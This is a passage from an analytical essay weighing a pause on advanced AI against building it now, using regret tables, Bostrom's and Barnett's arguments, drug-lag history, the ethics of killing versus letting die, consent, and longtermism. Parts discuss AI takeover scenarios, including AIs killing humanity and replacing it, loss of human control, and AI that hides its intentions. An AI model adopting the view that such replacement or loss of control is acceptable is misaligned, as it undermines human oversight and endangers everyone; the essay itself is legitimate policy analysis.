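For a ten-year pause, the lower figure is much closer to the truth. The gap narrows over longer periods. After fifty years, about two-thirds of the people now alive would have died under the rising rate, compared with 71 percent under Bostrom's constant rate. His simplification matters little for arguments about a permanent halt, but it nearly triples the estimated loss from a ten-year pause. It also affects estimates of how long a delay is worthwhile.

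Correcting the count of forgone benefits strengthens the case for a pause under minimax regret. The largest regret from pausing falls to 112. The largest regret from building immediately rises from 1,099 to 1,288, because more people would have lived to benefit from an AI that needed ten years' work.

Medical progress during the pause further reduces the forgone benefits. If existing models and ordinary research cut death rates by a quarter from the start, which is an optimistic assumption, the 112 falls to about 83.

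Slow trials do not necessarily lower the regret, because a fixed lag moves the loss from one group of people to another. Suppose cures take ten years after a launch to reach the world's patients. People who die in those ten years would have died with or without the pause, so they are no longer counted. People who die in the following ten years are counted instead, and by then the same population is older. With the rising death rate, the regret increases from 112 to about 149, while with Bostrom's constant hazard it falls from 301 to 234.

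Slow trials reduce the benefits a pause forgoes only if they are the bottleneck. If hospitals already have more good drug candidates than they can test each year, a more capable AI would mostly lengthen the queue, and a pause would forgo little until the queue ran out. Amodei and the sceptics disagree largely about this. He thinks much better drugs would get through trials faster.

### Deaths from slow drug approval

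People have counted deaths caused by caution before. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Most were born outside the United States, where an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work, and approvals slowed. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many useful drugs had reached British patients years earlier. Critics of the FDA called this delay the "drug lag" and began to estimate how many Americans had died because of it.

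One can estimate the lives lost to a drug's delay by multiplying the number of lives the drug saves each year by the years of delay. Under the same counterfactual test, a death counts only if the drug would have saved that patient and no other available treatment would have. In 1988, AIDS patients and their supporters made the argument against delay in a protest outside the FDA's headquarters. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval, which lets patients with serious diseases get a drug based on early signs that it works while trials continue. Regulators also continued to approve some harmful drugs. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which millions of people had taken, because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

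Serious observers now agree that drug regulators should consider deaths from delay, and it would be odd to ignore such deaths when deciding whether to pause AI. But the estimates are much firmer for drugs. Wardell was counting the harm from waiting for medicines that already existed and that doctors knew worked. The cures forgone during a pause are hypothetical, as is the AI that would find them. A regulator can also withdraw a bad drug after it has harmed some users, but that remedy would not be available if an AI killed everyone.

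The economist Robin Hanson has claimed that societies worried about a big change have typically "just blocked change indefinitely". A reader of his blog replied that his evidence comes from regions that held back while others went ahead. Under a global pause, no country would go ahead and show what the others were missing. That makes the forgone benefits hard to measure, and it may also make a pause harder to end.

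### Pauses that do not end

If a pause never ends, everyone alive is in the position of the patient who dies in 2036. Bostrom compares governments that keep extending a pause to a swimmer who means to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefit is still some way off, so they postpone again. He thinks this is less likely to happen with a pause that officials adopt for practical reasons than with one that a political movement against AI wins by making the whole idea of superintelligence shameful.

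Barnett sorts past moratoriums into two groups. Scientists or governments soon lifted some, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 one on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Others became open-ended bans. A 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests led to the 1963 treaty, and many countries still forbid human cloning. He also cites Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months in 2011 and later phased it out altogether. He notes that building reactors stayed legal in the United States, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990 because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

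Nuclear power is the most worrying of these precedents for anyone who wants AI's benefits, because it was already a working industry with paying customers. It is also the one Hanson's readers argued about most. One objected that the United States, China and France each still run dozens of reactors, and the reply was that nuclear power's potential had been vastly larger. Both can be right, because a technology can survive and still deliver only a small part of its potential.

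In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that open-ended legal limits would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. His estimate includes limits that begin as permanent law and limits that eventually end, so it is not the chance that a given pause becomes permanent. He expects extensions mainly because nobody knows how to prove an AI safe, especially one that might hide its intentions. A pause that lasts until someone has a proof could therefore last for decades. The argument depends partly on how a pause is worded, because a fixed end date would at least require somebody to decide again.

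His other main argument partly undermines the worry. He thinks that preventing advanced AI for a very long time would take something close to a world government, because any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich and because the cost of training AI keeps falling. If that is true, a permanent pause would be terrible but very hard to bring about.

Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent adds substantially to its regret once deaths are counted correctly. With the rising death rate, a pause that is certain to end has a regret of 112 life-years. A one-in-ten chance that it never ends raises this to 237, so the possible denial accounts for more of the regret than the expected delay. Supporters of a pause could therefore reduce its regret more by ensuring that it ends than by shortening it by a few years. Building now has the smaller maximum regret only if the chance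 of permanence exceeds about 47 percent, up from 38 percent with Bostrom's hazard.

### Lost income and services

The same test applies to money. Barnett thinks AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer, and a pause forgoes only the part of this gain that existing models would not have produced anyway. A healthy person who survives until a delayed cure arrives may have lost nothing by waiting, but someone who becomes rich in 2042 instead of 2032 has lost ten years of being rich.

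How much a pause's delay in income matters depends on what AI does for medicine. If the pause lasts ten years, someone with 40 years left loses a quarter of the years they would have lived rich. But if AI also raises life expectancy to 1,400 years, people who survive the pause can expect as many rich years after it as they would have had without it, and they lose only by waiting. An accelerationist therefore can't count both the lost income and the lost medical benefits in full, because the larger the medical gain, the less the delay in income matters to survivors.

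In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the services that a pause would forgo. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and work on more capable models. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, which need not kill everyone.

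In the slower policy, the company stops improving its models for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same work on its models needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers get no service for 30 months. They lose all the value they would have had in the first two years but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because computing power and quality grow so fast that most of the value comes late.

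That version allows for safety research turning out about 30 percent less productive than expected. If the company could rely on the expected productivity, it could study safety for seven and a half months and then keep serving customers during development. It would forgo 4.1 percent of services over five years and about half of those in the first two years, again with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

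Gan took the 75 percent risk figure and several other inputs from the AI Futures Project, and says they are judgements, not estimates. Other forecasters and AI researchers tend to give much lower risks. The more useful result is that the loss to customers from a pause of this kind looks ruinous over two years but fairly small over five, so anyone who quotes a figure for that loss needs to give the period as well.

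Most of the early loss comes from how the company uses its computers, and a pause need not take them away from customers. The AI Futures Project lists one version of a pause in which development stops and all computing power goes to customers. By Gan's formula, this would make the existing service about one and a half times as valuable each month, and for roughly the first year customers would be better off than if development had continued at full speed, because the improved models would not yet have made up the difference. But safety research would go at half its usual pace, which defeats much of the purpose of pausing.

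Gan also doesn't discount the services for the chance that a catastrophe prevents them. If a catastrophe would end them, full speed would deliver, on average, a little over a quarter of the five-year value it would deliver without one, because nearly all of that value comes after the dangerous period. The slower policy would deliver about 80 percent. Customers therefore miss out on 13 percent only if full speed would have been safe.

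## Whether a life not saved counts like a life taken

In every table so far, a year of life lost to a late cure counts as much as a year lost because an AI killed someone. Many people think it is worse to kill a person than to fail to save one. If they are right, the 301 life-years that an unnecessary pause forgoes cannot be compared year for year with the 1,099 that a premature launch can lose.

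The philosopher James Rachels argued in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting someone die is as bad as killing them, a view he called the Equivalence Thesis. He admitted that it was radical and contradicted some common intuitions, but thought those intuitions might reflect only prejudice, selfishness or upbringing. Anyone who fills in a regret table with unweighted life-years relies on this thesis.

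### Killing and letting die

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Rachels' best-known argument, which compares two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded from this that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

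Warren Quinn replied that the issue is what it takes to justify an act, not how much blame it deserves. Police may enter a house uninvited on grounds that would not excuse a neighbour, yet a police break-in without grounds is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Similarly, an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to rescue may be equally wicked, even though a killing needs a much stronger justification. Quinn's point matters for AI because accelerationists claim that its benefits justify the risk.

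*Doing, Allowing, and the State*, a paper on how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to governments, uses a standard example. Five people are drowning, and a driver can reach them in time only by running over and killing someone lying in the road with a broken leg. Most people think the driver must not do it. If they are right, one death that the driver causes outweighs five that the driver fails to prevent, and counting deaths alone would lead to the wrong choice.

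Quinn's explanation is that a person's body is theirs only if their say over it can override other people's greater needs. If others were allowed to kill someone whenever they stood to gain more than the victim lost, that person's body would belong to the community. Jonathan Bennett gave the distinction less moral weight. On his account, someone does harm if most of the other things they could have done would have avoided it, and allows harm if most would not. It is hard to see why that difference should matter morally. Bennett thought killing usually seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid.

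The wording of a choice also affects people's judgements. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that one plan would save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 people would die under the same plan. "Forgone benefits" and "people who die waiting" can likewise describe the same event, and the second probably makes a pause sound worse.

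Frances Kamm doubts that such effects explain the whole distinction. She imagines driving five healthy people to get antivenom before poisonous snakes overrun their town, and coming upon a person lying in the road. The five will lose their lives if she is late, just as that person will if she drives on, but it still seems wrong to run the person over.

### What a government does when it stops research

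A developer who launches a lethal AI clearly does harm, because the launch starts the events that kill people. Deciding not to build advanced AI is a clear case of allowing harm, since existing diseases are left to run their course. A government that enforces a pause is harder to classify because it stops somebody else from building.

In an online exchange with Barnett, one critic argued that most people would blame a patient's death on the disease, not on whoever had recently slowed research. Patients can sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have discovered the cure. Barnett answered that a pause actively prevents development. Someone who stopped an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head would harm the patient, and he thinks a government that forcibly blocks AI companies harms the people who would have benefited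 in the same way. The critic agreed about the surgeon but denied that force was the reason, since a surgeon who walked out halfway through an operation would also harm the patient. The critic thought a scientist forced to retire would be a victim, but the people waiting for the discovery would not.

The critic eventually conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, and objected only to holding regulators responsible for it. Saying that a pause "costs lives" would be fair, but saying that it "does harm" would hold its supporters to the higher standard that people apply to killing.

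Philosophers have studied similar cases in which someone withdraws protection or aid from people in danger. If a person jumps from a burning building and an enemy pulls away the net a firefighter has placed below, the enemy seems to kill the jumper. But if a man learns that his accountant is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save a starving village, and he phones to cancel the payment, he seems only to let the villagers die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan explains the difference partly by who provided the protection. Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a third category, preventing people from being saved, which he considers no worse than letting them die unless what they needed belonged to someone else.

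On either account, it matters who imposes the pause. An AI company that stops its own work withdraws its own help, like the man who phones his accountant. A government that stops the company blocks someone else's help, which is harder to justify. But the jumper's enemy removed a net that was already in place, while a pause stops someone from making a net, and nobody knows whether that net would have held. A government pause is more like an official closing a net-maker's workshop because it might blow up the street. Even if closing the workshop counts as preventing a rescue, the official is trying to protect people, which the enemy was not.

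In Cato Unbound, the philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues that even ordinary drug regulation wrongs patients, because approval rules violate their right to buy and use unapproved treatments. Jonathan Anomaly, reviewing her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, reports that she wants patients to have far more control over the risks they take for their own health. Her argument is hard to apply to a pause in AI development, because the right concerns risks that patients take with their own bodies, while launching an advanced AI puts everybody else at risk too.

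The economist Tyler Cowen complained during the COVID-19 pandemic that slow approval of the AstraZeneca vaccine was causing thousands of American deaths, and that nobody was protesting in the streets. He thought officials treated errors of omission too lightly. But like the drugs in Wardell's comparison, the vaccine already existed.

### Whether the distinction applies to governments

For a government, the distinction between killing and failing to save can count against a pause. If a company's AI kills everyone, the government has only failed to stop the company. But if the government enforces a pause, it acts itself, and some patients die who might have lived. Someone who gave extra weight only to what the government does would multiply the pause's regret of 301 and leave the regret of 1,099 for building now unchanged. Minimax regret would favor building now if the multiplier exceeded about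 3.7. However, it would be strange for a government to permit a lethal technology because someone else would be operating it.

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule avoid this result by rejecting the distinction between acts and omissions for governments. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), they assume for the sake of argument that each execution deters about eighteen murders, a finding that other researchers disputed. They argue that a government must have some policy on murder, and that calling its choice an omission doesn't excuse choosing the policy under which more people die. They also think people neglect "statistical lives", meaning victims whom nobody can identify in advance. The patients who would die during a pause are statistical lives. If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, a government should use the original table with no extra weights.

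Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepts that governments have special duties but denies that these make failing to deter a murder equivalent to carrying out an execution. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* defends the same position more fully. A government must spend money and employ people both to prevent crime and to avoid jailing the innocent, so it is always acting. But it inflicts the harm itself when it jails an innocent person, and not when it fails to prevent a crime. Its duty to protect citizens doesn't remove this difference, because the duty is also a reason not to harm them, just as a bodyguard's duty is a reason both to stop others from punching the client and not to punch the client himself.

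I think this defence is right that the distinction between taking a life and not saving one still applies to governments, but it gives little support to the multiplier of 3.7, because the defence is about a state that harms some people in order to help others. A pause also protects the patients whose treatments it delays, since a lethal AI would kill them too.

### Giving extra weight to deaths caused by AI

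Suppose a year of life that an AI takes from someone counts k times as much as a year that someone fails to gain. Kamm's account helps identify which years get this extra weight. She thinks a victim has a stronger claim to what they would have had anyway than to what they could have had only with the agent's help. If AI needs ten more years of work and a developer launches it now, each person loses 1,099 years on average. Only 40 of those years get the extra weight, because people would have had them without any AI. The other 1,059 depended on someone building a safe AI.

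The developer's active role in producing the cures gives them no extra moral weight to match the extra weight on harms it causes. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) reports an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm.

| Largest regret (weighted life-years per person) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
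|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,099 | 1,459 | 3,059 |
| Ten-year pause, then build | 301 | 312 | 1,558 |
| Never build | 1,360 | 1,360 | 1,360 |

The pause ranks first until k reaches about 44. Above that, never building AI ranks first, because launching after the pause also kills everyone if AI can never be safe.

If no pause is possible, building now has a largest regret of 40 times k, and never building still has 1,360. Building now therefore has the smaller largest regret until k reaches 34, a higher weight than many opponents of killing would use. Sunstein and Vermeule say that most modern philosophers who forbid killing allow an exception when it would prevent enough deaths, and Sunstein and Vermeule think eighteen is plausibly enough. Someone who would not kill one person to save five, but would to save eighteen, has a weight between 5 and 18 and would still build.

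This result depends on measuring losses in years. Everyone dies eventually in every cell of the table, so if we counted deaths instead, any k above 1 would favour never building.

Some people would rule out any option that could kill everyone rather than weigh that risk against the benefits. Such a rule would forbid building advanced AI either now or after a pause, leaving only the option of never building it. The rule is hard to apply consistently. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, so a workable rule needs a threshold. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would tolerate a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI and calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström gives no figure for his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he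 puts in double digits. He also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. At 2 percent per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

A threshold also requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and people use minimax regret largely to avoid making one.

### Killing 97 percent of people so that the rest live 1,400 years

Bostrom calculates that if the only choice is between building advanced AI at once and never building it, building it increases average remaining life as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. One reader of his paper responded with the example of killing 97 percent of people now so that the other 3 percent could each live 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous.

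In expected life-years, the trade is exactly as good as the gamble. The gamble has a 97 percent risk of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, which averages 42 years per person. In the trade, three people in every hundred live 1,400 years and the rest get nothing, which also averages 42. Both are more than the 40 years people would have without AI.

The reader argued that the trade is better than the gamble if one cares even slightly about people not yet born, because about 250 million survivors could have children, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody. If fairness were the concern, a lottery could choose the survivors and keep families together. The reader concluded that anyone willing to take the gamble should be willing to make the trade, but that nobody should be willing to make the trade.

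Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97 percent risk acceptable. His simple model shows only the effect on life expectancy. It omits distribution and the diminishing value of extra years, so he went on to build more complicated models. He added that killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were the same. A lottery would also leave people with very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would mind even if everyone started with the same chance.

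The diminishing value of extra years is a good reason to reject a 97 percent risk of death, since most people would prefer 40 certain years to a 3 percent chance of 1,400. But this reason applies equally to the gamble and the trade, because each person faces the same odds in both. The trade does differ in having unequal outcomes, though it is odd to prefer the gamble because nobody would survive if it failed. The difference between killing people and allowing them to die is more convincing, and so is the fact that people who launch an AI do not intend it to kill anyone. However, Bostrom's phrase about allowing progress is a much better description of a government that doesn't intervene than of the company that launches the AI.

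The reader also pointed out that in Bostrom's later models, launching is sometimes optimal even when the risk is high. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year, the best time to launch in one of them is when the risk is still 32 percent, so the equivalent trade would kill nearly a third of humanity.

### Who gains from speed

People have an average of 40 years left to live, but this varies widely. An 85-year-old might have five years left, and a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country might have sixty. Successful AI would keep the 20-year-old's yearly risk of death about where it already is, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting ten years. The 85-year-old, at a constant death rate of 0.2 per year, has only a 14 percent chance of surviving the pause.

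| Largest regret (life-years) | 85-year-old | 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 194 | 1,400 |
| Ten-year pause, then build | 1,206 | 50 |
| Never build | 1,395 | 1,340 |

Under minimax regret, the 85-year-old should want to build now and the 20-year-old should want a pause. If the yearly risk of death is constant, the answer changes at a life expectancy of about fourteen years, which gives a person an even chance of surviving the ten-year pause.

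Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or miserable also have reason to prefer speed, since they have less to lose and more to gain. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, a gap that their younger populations narrow but do not close.

From this he argues for speed by appealing to priority to the worse off, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. The old and the sick cannot wait for better odds, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch. But the weight may have to be very large to change the conclusion. If one person in ten were like the 85-year-old and the rest like the 20-year-old, a year for the old would have to count about twelve times as much as a year for the young for building now to be better than pausing.

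Whether the old are worse off is also debatable, since they have fewer years left but have already lived more. Bostrom rejects counting past years against them. He gives the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. He thinks comparing whole lifespans is more plausible. In rich countries, people now around 80 can expect the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of further medical progress. That again favours speed, although high infant mortality makes the pattern less clear in poor countries.

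The "full cup" view, on which life much beyond seventy adds little, has the opposite effect. It gives priority to the young, who could lose their share of life in a catastrophe, over the old, who have already had theirs. In the strictest version, years after seventy count for nothing, so the 85-year-old has nothing at stake. The 20-year-old has fifty years that count, and might expect to live 47 of them without AI and 49 if it succeeds. The largest regrets are then 49 for building now, 37 for pausing and 2 for never building. These figures leave out better health and greater wealth before seventy, so they understate the gain from success.

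Bostrom, who rejects this view, also cites evidence that others misjudge what old people want. In the study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, the people who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up some of their remaining life for better health. A year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to do so.

Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out between the young and the old. Many grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren also love their grandparents.

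### Consent

In the opening example of Häggström's 2025 paper, a taxi driver asks a family whether he should try to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. They say no. Unlike the driver, the heads of AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

Häggström wants democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not demand consent from every individual, as doctors do before surgery, because that would give everyone a veto and stop nearly every large project. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of at least "a solid majority of the world's population". He also criticises as paternalistic the idea that people who reject the gamble are confused about what they really want.

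One reply is that people dying now have not consented to a delay either. If everyone had a veto, an 85-year-old could block the pause just as a 20-year-old could block the launch, and no option would be left. Supporters of a pause can answer that imposing a danger on someone requires their consent, but declining to help them does not. That answer works for a company that stops voluntarily, but it is weaker for a government that forces the company to stop, for the reason Barnett gave.

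*Doing, Allowing, and the State* offers a better answer for governments. States forbid people to take the law into their own hands, so some people suffer harm they could have prevented. The paper argues that such limits wrong nobody if the state imposes them fairly and they make each person more secure. A pause could meet this condition for most people, but the 85-year-old could reasonably deny that it does, since a pause risks 1,206 of their expected years and building now risks only 194. A fair pause might therefore have to offer the old and the gravely ill something in return, such as more money for research on their diseases or earlier access to experimental drugs.

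Requiring consent removes rows from the table. If a majority refuses an immediate launch but would accept one after ten years, building now is no longer an option. In the original table, the largest regret from pausing then falls from 301 to 31, because regret counts only gains from available options. Accelerationists would rightly object that the patients still die. Keeping the row for comparison, but forbidding anyone to choose it, would still show their loss. If the majority would also refuse a launch after ten years, the pause becomes permanent and everyone misses the gain.

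If people voted by their own regrets, the pause would probably win easily, since half the world's population is under about 31, and its opponents would mostly be people who would die before the next vote.

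## Existing people, future people and the size of the loss

If AI kills everyone, the original regret table shows a loss of at most 1,099 life-years per person, because it counts only people alive today. Including their unborn children and everyone who might have lived after them can make that loss hundreds or thousands of times larger, while the loss from a ten-year pause hardly changes.

On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now count, while the impersonal view also includes lives that may or may not come to exist. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives a reason for leaving out even a child who will be born next year. Almost any large decision changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so a pause would lead to different future people than an immediate launch would, and no particular future person would be better or worse off because of the decision. He makes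 an exception for embryos that already exist.

The view has an awkward consequence for pauses. More than a billion children would be born during a ten-year pause, and their interests would be ignored when a government decides whether to start it but counted in full when somebody decides whether to launch advanced AI at the end.

### The argument of *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom starts with an apparent argument for haste. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. With advanced technology, each star could power about 10^42 computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes perhaps 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support about 10^38 simulated people at once, or roughly that many lives per century, so each second of delay in settling it loses about 10^29 potential lives. For readers who doubt that a simulation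 can be a person, he also calculates the loss for biological people. At ten billion people per star, each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even for a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible and might therefore put speed first. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically hasten or delay technology by years or decades, so a delay would lose only a small fraction of the future that extinction would lose entirely. He calculates that cutting existential risk, which he defines as the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

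His figure follows if the future lasts more than a billion years and every year of it is equally valuable, since one percent of a billion is ten million. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause loses one part in a hundred million of a billion-year future, so the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by that much.

Bostrom thinks the argument works on any view, not just strict utilitarianism, that gives a person's welfare the same importance regardless of when that person lives or how many other happy people there are. He adds that discounting later welfare somewhat would not change the conclusion.

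### The regret table with future people

Even a far smaller future shows the effect. Suppose successful AI would allow a population of eight billion future people, besides those now alive, to last for the next million years. Each year of that future contains one life-year for every person alive today, so the million years add 1,000,000 to the payoff in the table's unit. A ten-year delay subtracts 10. Suppose also that without AI, future people would have only a tenth as many life-years, because some other disaster would end that future sooner. Bostrom's 2026 paper gives a reason to expect this, since he thinks dangers from other technologies will probably grow.

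| Regret, counting future people (life-years per person now alive) | Safe now | Safe after ten years' work | Never safe | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 1,001,089 | 100,040 | 1,001,089 |
| Ten-year pause, then build | 311 | 0 | 100,031 | 100,031 |
| Never build | 901,360 | 901,049 | 0 | 901,360 |

The regret of an unnecessary pause rises only from 301 to 311, while the regret of launching ten years too early rises from 1,099 to about a million. These figures also reverse an odd result in the original table, where an unnecessary pause had more than seven times the regret of killing everyone in a world where AI could never be safe. Killing everyone in that world now has more than 300 times the regret of the pause.

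The pause still ranks first, but its largest regret is now in the never-safe column, because the developers launch after ten years regardless of what they have learned. If they had a perfect test and abandoned a lethal system, the pause's largest regret would be only 311.

Never building advanced AI has a large regret because it gives up nine tenths of the future. A pause that becomes permanent gives up the same amount. If AI is safe now, a one-in-ten chance that the pause never ends raises the pause's regret from 311 to about 90,400. On the impersonal view, then, the length of a pause hardly matters compared with whether it ends.

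These results depend heavily on how much of the future people could have without AI. If they could have none of it, never building AI would be as bad as a catastrophe, and its largest regret would be about a million. If they could have all of it, its largest regret would be 1,360 and it would rank first, because pausing would still end in a lethal launch if AI could never be safe. Without a safety test, the ranking switches when people could have about half of the future without AI.

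### Why Bostrom's two papers disagree

In 2003 Bostrom told utilitarians to put safety before speed, and in 2026 he argued that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The main change is that he first counted everyone who might ever live and later counted only people who exist now.

The last section of Bostrom's 2003 paper already considers what someone who holds the person-affecting view should do. If nobody now alive would live to enjoy the settled galaxies, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom put this loss "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make preventing extinction very important but not overriding.

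But he thought it would be overconfident to give less than about a 1 percent chance to breakthroughs, such as a halt to ageing, that would let some people now alive share in that future. For a person-affecting utilitarian, it isn't enough for humanity to reach that future without the people who exist now, many of whom will die of old age if technology advances slowly. Such a utilitarian must weigh that danger against the danger of extinction. The 2026 paper quantifies this trade-off.

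The point also appears in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, summarises the argument that the person-affecting perspective favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

Bostrom originally planned to analyse the impersonal view in the 2026 paper too. He left it for later work, which he warns "might never get done", and says other important factors would affect which date is best overall. In discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible one. Critics still have some reason to complain, because the paper often states its conclusions, including the comparison with surgery, without repeating that they depend on the person-affecting view.

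### Predicting effects over billions of years

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that even people who care about future generations should reject the impersonal argument. He is replying to longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should largely decide what people do now. He points out that experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, and that nobody would accept a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years. He thinks the same standard applies to AI policy, which should concentrate on effects that people can predict, such as earlier cures.

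The usual answer is that the long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of a housing policy. The effects of a rent freeze mix with those of thousands of other causes until nobody can trace them. But if everyone dies, there will be no people in a thousand years or in a million, and we can predict this without knowing what people would have done had they survived.

The argument does require that nothing else would have wiped out the difference. Tarsney models this condition in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he compares spending a million dollars on public health in poor countries with spending it on research to prevent a pandemic that could end civilisation. The benefit of preventing the pandemic lasts only until some later event cancels it, such as another disaster that kills the people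 whom the research saved. Tarsney finds that the case for prioritising the far future holds on some plausible assumptions, but on others it depends on being willing to act on small chances of enormous benefits.

A simple version of this idea fits the regret table. If some other event has a constant yearly chance r of ending humanity, the future lasts 1/r years on average. If r is one in a thousand, the future lasts a thousand years instead of a million. The loss to future people is then about 1,000 life-years per person now alive, which is no longer far larger than everything else in the table.

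But uncertainty about the distant future also reduces the benefits that Barnett wants to count. A life expectancy of 1,400 years depends on a prediction about the next 1,400 years, and the same one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone would reduce it to about 580. Charlie Guthmann made a related complaint in reply to Barnett, that one can't claim ignorance about the harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed. Barnett could count only the benefits over the next few decades, which are easier to predict, but then the person-affecting case for speed leaves out most of the 1,400 years.

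### A civilisation of AIs

Barnett's other objection is that a catastrophe caused by AI need not end civilisation. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, but AIs that killed everyone would presumably still exist, and they might build a civilisation and settle the galaxies. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but the future that Bostrom describes could still happen, with AIs in it. If so, the loss is confined to people now alive, and the original table was right.

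This assumes that the AIs would outlast humanity. Toby Tremlett replied that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AIs could keep running without humans. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would eventually fail and the AIs would stop too. Such a catastrophe would resemble the asteroid, although Tremlett thinks it unlikely.

The argument also assumes that the lives of AIs would be worth about as much as human lives. Some people doubt that AIs would be conscious, in which case their civilisation might contain no experience. Barnett thinks this doubt gives biological brains a special status without justification. Dylan Richardson considers AI consciousness plausible but suspects that AI minds would be much stranger than Barnett imagines. They might have only brief episodes of experience that end with each task, or there might be one enormous mind instead of billions.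 Barnett's argument depends on AIs both having experiences and creating a great many good lives.

David Denkenberger made a more mathematical objection. He argued that with stakes this large, the loss is confined to the present generation only if the value of a future run by AIs differs from that of one run by people by less than one part in a billion, which is extremely unlikely. Barnett answered that this assumes people who avoid a takeover now will keep control for billions of years. If they would lose control later anyway, preventing a takeover now gains only a period of human control that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replied that Barnett's answer works only if people are certain to lose control later. If there is even a 1 percent chance that they would keep it, the stakes remain astronomical.

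In the million-year example, suppose that a future run by AIs would be 10 percent less valuable than a human one, and that if people avoid a takeover now, they have a 1 percent chance of keeping control. The expected loss to the future is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 life-years per person now alive, which is about as large as the loss to people now alive. With Bostrom's much larger numbers, the loss to the future would be far greater.

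Denkenberger's argument shows that the two futures would almost certainly differ in value, but not which would be better. Barnett has argued elsewhere that AIs might turn out to have better values than people, and that nobody has much evidence either way. Someone who thought an AI future equally likely to be better or worse, and by the same amount, would expect no loss on average. Denkenberger says that the vast majority of people think an AI future would be worse. Their opinion is weak evidence, because they have an interest in the answer. A better reason to agree with them is that an AI that had just killed eight billion people to get its way would have shown that it cared little about the welfare of others, so it would be unlikely to fill the galaxies with happy lives.

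### Concern for descendants

Even if only existing people count, many of them care about what happens after they die. A critic of Bostrom's 2026 paper suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. The critic was sure the politicians would call it a catastrophe, yet very little would have gone wrong if only existing people's lifespans and well-being counted.

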